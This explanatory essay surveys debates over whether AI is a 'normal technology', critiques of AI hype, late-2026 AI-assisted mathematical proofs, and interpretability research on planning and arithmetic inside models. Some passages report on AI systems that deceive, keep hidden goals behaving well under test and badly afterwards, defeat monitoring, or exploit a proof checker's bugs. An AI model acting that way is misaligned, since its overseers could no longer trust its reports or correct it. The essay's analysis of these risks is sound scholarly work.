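The best-known criticism came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argued that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. Its example was Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company took Grok down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions.

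They also cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor later cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures measure different things, so neither is enough to establish how much doctors rely on AI.

A more serious objection is that AI laboratories can use their own newest models without approval from anything like a hospital committee. If those models speed up research, their successors could become much more capable while other businesses are still deciding what to buy. The average firm's caution limits how fast AI changes the economy, but it does not limit what a capable agent could do for the first person who gives it internet access and some money.

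The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are useful while AI is close to human ability, but its members think these measures will fail against much more capable AI. They compare the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which has to worry about whether its own employees are spies even if its computer security is good.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that the main limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also wrote that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

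External limits on AI depend on people to maintain them. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will make a system prove itself in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. They imagine telling a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before giving it important work. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will take orders too literally, but a poor one to the fear that it will behave well in every test and badly afterwards. It also assumes that nobody will skip the tests.

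The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's essay in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). He noted that they had never called AI boring or unimportant. He accepted their case about jobs but thought that AI's dangers might justify keeping some products off the market. In May 2026, they addressed misuse more directly in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), conceding that attackers can use AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it. Their case against restrictions meant to prevent misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

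Kapoor and Narayanan take their evidence from computer security. For years, free programs called fuzzers have fed unusual inputs to software and found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited more than attackers because they could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that attackers could gain the advantage for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They want governments to pay for better defences for these services. To guard against biological weapons, they propose screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials.

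They do not reject every precaution. They call a rule "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for it, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They describe American chip export controls as a modest step and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. But they expect any restriction to gain only a few months, because rivals and open models catch up. Those months could help a hospital a great deal if it used them to fix its software, but some hospitals have no money to do so.

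### When hidden goals would matter

Evidence about how models work inside would not change the economic argument. Even if researchers proved that a model understood contract law, law firms would still need to redesign their work around it, and courts would still need rules on who is liable for its mistakes.

The safety argument is more vulnerable to new research findings. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast it with nuclear war, which no measurement can rule out.

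The AI Futures Project rejects the distinction, arguing that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The group also points out that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID pandemic as too uncertain to prepare for. Even if the distinction holds, it is a reason to study the risk, and governments would still have to decide what to do during the research.

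Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models already show some deception, but they regard it as "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". This is partly because defenders can examine a system's internals, although they say the value of doing so depends on the system's design and on investment in interpretability. If researchers kept finding lasting, hidden goals that tests and monitors had missed, that confidence would be hard to defend and the case for restrictions before release would be stronger. Reliable methods of detecting such goals would support their view. Evidence that a model has an accurate world model would neither weaken nor support it, since they already expect very capable systems.

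### Hype that could be true

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, define hype as speculative, industry-led stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They object to what these stories lead to, which they call AI entrenchment, in which money and power collect in the AI industry, AI spreads rapidly into many parts of life, and the public loses its say over where the technology goes. Other critics of hype usually say that companies exaggerate, and they often want to teach the public how AI works.

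An accurate statement can have the same effect. Suppose a company tells a town council that AI will transform the economy and that the town must approve a data centre now or be left behind. Even if the forecast turns out to be right, the residents have lost the chance to ask who will pay for the electricity, or to refuse.

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green therefore recommend contestation over literacy. They want people to undermine the legitimacy of those who promote hype and to organise for other uses of money and technology. Opposition to data centres is one example of what this can involve. Green testified to lawmakers about the economic and environmental effects of AI infrastructure, according to *Media Mentions*, a page kept by the university's School of Information (UMSI). Green also told Fortune that hostility to data centres was "real and organic", and the Ford School's *Green* (2026) repeats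 the remark.

Blix and Glimmer, who are also critics of the industry, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling AI a con or a bubble is "dangerously inadequate". They mention people who lost visas because AI tools had flagged something they said. Pointing out that the software doesn't understand language would not undo that harm.

Protest against AI can feed hype. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) presents public fear of AI as a moral panic that companies help to create. It argues that vague anger at "AI" treats many different products as one powerful thing, which helps the firms selling them and distracts from actual harm. Its proposed remedies include technical literacy, better regulation and more democratic input. *AI Literacy* (2026) offers a way to combine technical and democratic approaches, through lessons that also teach people to question the assumptions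 built into AI systems and take part in governing them.

Campaigners who discredit AI companies without considering whether the companies' claims are accurate could lead legislators to dismiss a true warning, such as one that a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Evidence about model internals would hardly affect Chowdhary, Zhang and Green's conclusion. Proof that a model understands language would not give a town more control over its power supply, and a company could use it to raise more money. Evidence about politics would matter more. The case for choosing contestation over literacy would be weaker if communities that learned how AI works later won better terms from developers.

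## Does training to predict text limit what a model can do?

Unlike Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's economic argument, the autocomplete claim can be tested against what models do. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These results rule out some versions of the claim, but not those about what a model's words mean, because a proof doesn't settle that question.

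### "Just a" next-token predictor

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of describing a system in low-level terms, such as statistical calculation, linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concluding from that description alone that the system lacks some higher-level ability. The description may be true without ruling out the ability. A chess program that only compares and copies numbers can beat grandmasters, and people can do algebra with brains made of cells that pass signals to one another.

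To rule out an ability, a critic has to show that no arrangement of the kind of operations a model performs could produce it. Senator Ted Cruz offered no such argument when he dismissed AI as computer code. Millière and Buckner complain that critics treat these questions as purely theoretical, and so make sweeping claims that no experiment could disprove.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, calls the same habit "Justaism", after sentences such as "GPT is justa next-token predictor". In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI* (2024), he wrote that people who talk this way confuse the question of whether AI will match people at every task or threaten their existence with the question of whether it will ever "truly think". Someone could answer yes to either question and no to the other. Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, so he was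 not neutral, but the distinction doesn't depend on his neutrality.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution, which favoured human genes that helped people survive and reproduce. People can prove theorems even though evolution never selected for proving them. The analogy is a good argument against the view that a system can only do what its training explicitly rewards, but it can't show that text prediction has produced any particular ability.

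### What text leaves out

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller don't commit the fallacy, because they give a separate reason for their conclusion: a learner who sees only text can't find out what the text is about.

The words "left" and "right" show why this is a serious point. A learner with access only to text could discover that most people write with their right hand, that the heart sits slightly to the left and that British drivers keep left. But if someone swapped the two words in every document before training, the learner would find the same relations between words, and nothing in them would reveal which side of the body either word refers to. A child learns which side is which when somebody points to a hand. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the general difficulty the symbol grounding problem in 1990, and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in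 Chinese.

One reply is that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms, because other English speakers could tell them apart. A model's words might get their meaning from human writers in the same way. Philosophers disagree about whether this works for a system that may not intend to refer to anything.

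Another reply is that few current systems learn from text alone. Many also train on images, and an agent that runs a program receives output that no person wrote. Bender and Koller explicitly left such systems out of their thesis.

Even if the argument succeeds against a model trained only on text, it supports a narrower conclusion than the one legislators usually hear. A lack of contact with the world limits what a model's words refer to, but leaves open how much the model can work out from the relations between those words. For example, a learner that could never identify its own left hand could still write correct directions to the station.

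### Predicting the last line of a calculation

Arithmetic consists almost entirely of such relations, so it is a good test of what a model can learn by predicting text. Suppose a model in training reaches a line it has never seen, "48,317 + 26,905 =", and the document continues with "75,222".

A memorised table would be enough for common sums. A table of 8,100 entries covers every pair of two-digit numbers, and many of those sums appear often in ordinary text. But a table for five-digit numbers would need 8.1 billion entries, and one for ten-digit numbers would need 8.1 × 10¹⁹, about 27 million times the number of tokens in Dolma, an open text collection.

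A table of sums doesn't help with a sum that isn't in it. A model might learn only that two five-digit numbers add up to something between 20,000 and 199,998, and spread its guesses evenly over that range. It would then give the right answer a probability p of about 1 in 180,000, for a loss (−ln p) of about 12.1. A model with a reliable method of adding might give the answer a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.01. Training therefore favours the method, although it scores only the predicted text.

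In *I Had A Dream*, Aaronson imagines an argument with another computer scientist. She says that a program that looks up stored human answers is garbage, that a bigger table is only more garbage, and that a trained network is no different. Aaronson starts to object that the number of possible questions grows exponentially. The calculations above support his objection, because the possible questions soon outnumber the entries any table could hold.

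However, a model may not learn a method even when training favours it. It might memorise common sums and estimate the rough size of the others, but get their middle digits wrong. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, wrote in 2022 that machine learning seemed to fail at adding many numbers or multiplying large ones. He quotes that passage in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, and admits that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. Researchers have to test a model on unfamiliar cases or examine its internal calculations to learn which method it uses.

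### From matching text to getting results

Pure prediction does impose one real limit, because documents contain mistakes and training rewards a model for predicting them. Suppose that for some type of problem only one written solution in ten is right, and the other nine make the same error. Let *p* be the probability that the model writes the right solution. Pretraining minimises the average loss:

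−0.1 ln *p* − 0.9 ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest at *p* = 0.1, so the ideal predictor makes the error exactly as often as the writers did.

Reinforcement learning changes what the model is trained to do. If a program gives each answer 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the expected reward is *p*, the probability that the model answers correctly, which is highest at *p* = 1. Training then pushes the model towards right answers, even when they differ from what people usually write.

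Reinforcement learning can teach a model solutions that it almost never produced after pretraining. Defenders of the claim can answer that it only strengthens attempts the model already makes, and that those attempts come from pretraining. That is true of any single round, but each round starts from the model that the previous one improved. Once earlier rounds have made the first steps of a ten-step solution likely, the model can produce the whole solution often enough for training to reward it.

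The grade also comes from outside the text. Training against a checker deliberately supplies enormous numbers of the kind of test that Bender and Koller had treated as a partial exception to their argument. It works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics and software, and it teaches the model the wrong thing if the grading is faulty.

### Three results from the autumn of 2026

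Proving new theorems is a demanding test of whether models only repeat what they have read, since nobody has written the proofs down before. The proofs are also unusually easy to check, because a mathematician or a model can write them as code in the programming language Lean and a computer can verify every step.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth three-dimensional motion could break down. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal AI system and includes a written proof and a Lean version.

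According to OpenAI's account, quoted in a blog post by Willison (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of $1 million each. It set its agents to work on all the open ones. They reached this proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version.

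People had done much of the earlier work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems with help from Claude and from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Their work drew on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about this work had reached the company. OpenAI denied seeing the work and said Buckmaster's recent prompts to Codex could not have influenced its model, Live Science reported.

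OpenAI's proof also allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. Howlett (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result that needs no outside force. OpenAI's theorem still holds, but the argument over credit makes it the least useful of the three for judging originality, because outsiders can't tell how much of the approach OpenAI's system found on its own.

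#### VP ≠ VNP

The second result concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The definitions stay nearly identical for larger grids. Written out in full, either calculation for a 20-by-20 grid is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

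In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there isn't one. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof that Valiant was right, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. Anthropic's shows that computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid with additions and multiplications takes at least

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps for some constant *c*. A polynomial such as *n*⁵ equals 2^(5 log *n*) when the logarithm is to base 2, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*. So no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, as Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. Both proofs come with Lean versions.

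People contributed little directly to Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP. An internal Claude model found it, wrote the 70-page paper and produced some 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). The proof does draw on earlier human work, however. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes how it adapts a tool of Volker Strassen's to split the problem into two cases, and settles one of them by diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". The proof almost entirely bypasses the elaborate programme that mathematicians had built to attack the question.

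The result is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the best-known open problem in computer science, but it does not settle P ≠ NP itself. Fortnow thinks that problem is still "far out of reach for man or machine".

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture Bernhard Riemann made in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. If each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1 in ln *x* chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498. The error of about 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

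Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, made with Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) The volunteers made four checks:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis, so the code was aimed at the right target.
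- Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written programs checked the raw proof, including two with mathematical guarantees that they can't accept a false one.

The last check addressed a fear about AI in particular. Breitner (2026), who created one of those two programs, recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried an agent might find it easier to exploit a bug in Lean than to prove a theorem. Breitner had seen no agent try this unless asked to.

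According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge played a large part in the proof, guiding the search for months, first in a simpler mathematical setting and then in one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone.

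### What a proof can refute

Aaronson (2026) jokingly titled his announcement *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The joke works against the version of the claim that says models only repeat or rearrange stored text, because no document contained these proofs. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the Riemann library alone is probably longer than all the Lean code people have ever written. A program that spliced passages together at random would have almost no chance of passing a checker that rejects a proof for a single invalid step.

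The proofs use known techniques, but so do human mathematicians, so calling the proofs recombination doesn't show a limit on what a system can discover. Marcus's point about guidance affects how much credit Alpöge deserves, but it doesn't show that the model was repeating stored text, because Alpöge had no finished proof to give it. Models also don't always need such help. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems, and most of its results came from a single prompt, according to Quanta's account in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

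These systems had also been trained further after learning to predict text, and they worked with tools and with software that could reject their mistakes. Their success therefore can't show what prediction alone would achieve. This hardly matters for a legislator, because companies build and sell the finished systems.

Whether the models understand the mathematics is a separate question. Bender and Koller's argument applies least to mathematics, since a proof depends on relations between symbols and never requires anyone to point at a physical object. Correctness doesn't require understanding, either. Lean's checkers follow rules mechanically, and they confirmed a proof that, according to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), no human could reasonably claim to understand. A philosopher who thinks understanding requires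 consciousness or experience of the world can accept all three theorems without changing that view.

The proofs are also little evidence that models have aims of their own, as Stuart Russell has suggested they may. OpenAI's agents pursued one result for days, which shows that a model can keep working towards a target people have set. Evidence for Russell's suggestion would have to come from a model pursuing an aim that nobody had assigned it.

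Reliability is the most practical gap. Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that OpenAI's system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received for the October release. Aaronson wrote that by late November, mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but none that had one. A chatbot's medical or legal advice has no such certificate.

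## What interpretability research has found inside models

A correct proof is good evidence that a model can do mathematics, but it reveals little about how the model does it, which is what much of the autocomplete claim is about. Someone who calls a chatbot a text predictor may mean that it contains only statistics about which words go together, that it picks each word without preparing for later ones, or that it goes straight from a question to an answer without working anything out in between. Interpretability researchers have tested all three ideas by examining the calculations inside models.

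To produce a token, a model turns the text so far into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which updates the lists. Interpretability researchers with access to the model can record every number, change some of them partway through and let the rest of the calculation run as usual, which gives them a great advantage over people who study brains. But nobody knows in advance what the numbers stand for.

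### Finding information and showing that a model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's internal activity. To find out whether a model keeps track of tense, for example, they could record its activity on thousands of sentences, label each sentence as past or present, and train the probe to guess the label from the activity alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activity contains information about tense.

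Finding information inside a model with a probe is weak evidence about how the model works. Even an untrained network passes along a good deal of information about its input, so researchers have to compare the trained network with an untrained one. The information may also be present without affecting the model's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its outputs many steps ahead, even though counting in twos doesn't require planning.

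Researchers can use a causal intervention to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They change the activity that the probe reads and check whether the model's output changes as their explanation predicts. Similarly, a thermometer and a thermostat both carry information about a room's temperature, but warming each by hand would show that only the thermostat controls the heating.

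People who make the autocomplete claim can accept almost any result from a probe without giving up the claim, as Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did with early evidence of grammar inside BERT. Word statistics reflect the world that people write about, so a model's activity is likely to contain traces of that world. A successful intervention is harder to reconcile with the claim, because if editing a model's internal map changes the directions it gives to match the new map, the model was using the map to produce its text.

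### A network that learned Othello

The best-known experiment of this kind, from 2022, used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of the changing colours of discs all over the board.

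In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with the same general design as GPT-2 only on lists of Othello moves. Each playable square was a token, so a game was like a sentence of up to 60 words. The researchers gave the network no rules, no indication that there was a board and no information about which squares were next to each other. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. They then tested the network on games that were not in its training data, and trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white.

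| Network | Share of top predictions that were illegal moves | Probe's error rate at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

Memorised games can't explain the bottom row. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

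The researchers then edited the network's internal board in each of 1,000 test positions. They adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading of one square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one, and let the network finish its calculation. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board allowed eight moves, for instance, the researchers compared the network's eight most likely moves with those eight and counted every wrong inclusion and every omission. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

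Another 1,000 positions cannot be reached in any legal game, so they could not have been in the network's training data. For these positions, the edit cut the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. It is hard to see how memorized games could explain this result.

Simple linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the network's activity, had never got their error rate below 20%. Li and colleagues had needed a more elaborate type, which might have been working out part of the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes did poorly because they were trained to label discs as black or white, while the network records them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next. With the labels changed,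 a linear probe identified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly.

That made editing the board much simpler. Each label corresponds to a direction in the network's activity, and the researchers only had to add some of that direction at each layer:

new activity = old activity + α × direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty"

Here the number α sets the strength of the edit. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues also noticed that late in a game the network often computed the legal moves before it had computed the whole board correctly, so it can't rely on the board alone to find them.

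The interventions matter because a network can contain information that it does not use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 paper, researchers could read the board from a smaller version of the network with only one layer, but editing the network's representation of the board did not change the moves as it should have. In a network with four layers, the edits worked. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

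These results contradict the claim that training on sequences produces no internal structure. The network was trained only to predict the next token, and it built a working model of the board because that was a good way to predict it. Sriram Krishnan raised this research with Martin Casado. It only partly answers Casado's doubts about reasoning, since keeping track of a board is different from reasoning about one. It also doesn't answer Bender and Koller's point about what words refer to, since the network would have learned the same thing from the same games played on a mirror image of the board. Othello, with its few fixed rules, is also far more orderly than the world that English describes.

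### From Dallas to Austin

Language models are much harder to study than a network trained on only one game, because each unit, or neuron, typically responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

The Anthropic team trained a substitute for part of Claude that approximately reproduces that part's activity using 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at any time, and a person can often name what activates one, such as mentions of Texas. The researchers then traced which features strengthened which others in producing an answer. Their diagram of these connections describes the substitute, so they treated it as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by changing the corresponding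 activity in Claude itself.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The published examples are successes, so they show that a mechanism exists in Claude but not how common it is. They fall far short of the solution to the "black box" problem that Casado described to senators in 2023.

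One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude answered "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, but a model could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from sentences that mention both. The diagram suggested that Claude uses both methods. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin", while a separate route linked Dallas directly to Austin.

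The researchers tested the longer route in several ways:

- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals.
- When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude gave an answer that was not a capital, while the Texas features stayed largely as they were.
- When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

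The California features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. Dallas was still in the question, and an association between Dallas and Austin alone would not have led a model to name the capital of California. Claude had worked out the state and used it to find the capital without writing the state down, which contradicts the claim that models have no intermediate reasoning steps. This reasoning had only two steps, though, and the experiment can't establish how long such a chain could become.

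To study the features that make up these steps, the researchers also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active each time, including ones for smallness and for opposites, while separate features represented the language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, Claude gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.

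The edits had to be unnaturally strong, and the synonym edit took about six times the usual activity. But the three prompts had hardly any words in common, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model contains only statistics about which words go together. Claude had something closer to a concept of smallness that it could express in three languages. The features were not perfectly neutral between languages, since English seemed to be the default output language.

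### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Rhyming poetry is a good test of planning because the last word of a line must both rhyme and follow sensibly from the words before it. A system that picked each word without preparing for later ones would write most of the line and then look for a rhyme that fit. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to do this.

Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers examined Claude's activity at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, they found features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit". The rabbit features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, which prepares for a comparison with an animal.

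Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers also added features for an unrelated word, either "rabbit" or "green", at the line break. Claude ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, usually rewriting the rest of the line to fit. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

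Claude chose some tokens because of a word it had not yet reached, which contradicts the claim that a model can't plan ahead. It still produced one token at a time, so it was accurate to describe its output as next-token prediction. The plan covered a single line of the poem. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude does not always plan.

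Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its weights, but they could look for the same behaviour in models that anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a group that included researchers at Google DeepMind, tested 23 such models from Google, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba. It split planning into forward planning, in which a model represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, in which the model uses that representation to choose the words leading up to it.

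Their method needed no substitute model. They recorded a model's activity at the end of many first lines that rhymed with "sing", did the same for lines that rhymed with "light", and subtracted one average from the other:

edit = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

The researchers added the result to the model's activity at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. Before the edit, Google's Gemma 2 followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the edit, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and only the models weakest at rhyming did much worse.

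To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues showed the model the second line of each couplet without its last word and without the first line, so the model had nothing to rhyme with. If it still supplied a word with the right sound more often than chance, the earlier words in the line must have been leading to that rhyme. All 23 models passed this test. Lines written under the edit led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

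The group also traced part of the mechanism in a version of Gemma 2. In four couplets, two small components that copy information from earlier tokens accounted for 59% to 93% of the edit's effect. Both copied from the end of the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen, one of whom works at Anthropic, tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on a simpler task. A model that is about to call someone "an accountant" has to output "an" rather than "a" before it reaches the noun. The largest model they examined closely, with 14 billion weights, did this reliably. It had features for "accountant" that were active before it produced the article, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. The effect depended mostly on intermediate features, so the model was not simply associating "an" with accountants.

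Hanna and Ameisen were more sceptical about planning in poetry. They could change the rhyme in the larger Qwen-3 models by editing activity at the end of the first line, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. They concluded that when these models write couplets, they plan forward to a rhyme but seldom plan backward by choosing earlier words to fit it. Maar and colleagues, who also studied Qwen-3 models but used a different test, disagree with them about how much of a line is shaped by its planned rhyme. Both groups found that the end of the first line influences a word several tokens later.

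Model size seems to matter too, as both groups found stronger planning in larger models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and found information about the coming rhyme concentrated at the end of the first line, while the signal at the line break appeared only as models grew. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for Claude's line-break plan in several small open models and did not find it, but describes the effect as "not recovered" rather than refuted. That fits the results of Maar and colleagues, who could strongly change the rhyme from the line break in only two of the models they tested, including Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. In the others, the last word before the break carried the information.

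### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. A model could memorise every sum of two-digit numbers, or it could learn the method that children learn at school, which adds the last digits, carries the one and then adds the tens. Claude did neither. It worked along two routes at once:

- One route estimated the size of the answer. It treated the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and concluded that the sum was somewhere near 92.
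- The other route found only the last digit. It recognised that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum had to end in 5.

Claude estimated that the sum was near 92 and used a memorised addition table to find that it ended in 5, which gave the answer 95. Defenders of the "just autocomplete" claim would expect some memorisation, but the table covered only the 100 sums of two single digits. Claude combined it with an estimate to add numbers far beyond the table.

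When the researchers suppressed features for a number ending in 6, Claude answered 98. The route that estimated the size still worked, but the last digit was now 8, as if Claude had added 9 and 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. So one route can fail while the other still works, roughly as the explanation predicts, but the explanation is incomplete.

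The feature for adding a 6 to a 9 was also active in text that contained no sums. One example was an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal published one volume a year, so Claude could work out the date by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. It predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where Claude had to add a duration of about 39 minutes to a start time ending in 6.

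These experiments contradict the claim that models have no intermediate steps, and they are clearer evidence against it than the example about the capital of Texas. Claude needed both the rough estimate and the last digit to reach an answer, and neither is itself an answer to the question. The reference to *Polymer* also shows how predicting text can teach arithmetic, because adding was the best way to guess the next few characters even though nobody had asked the model for a sum.

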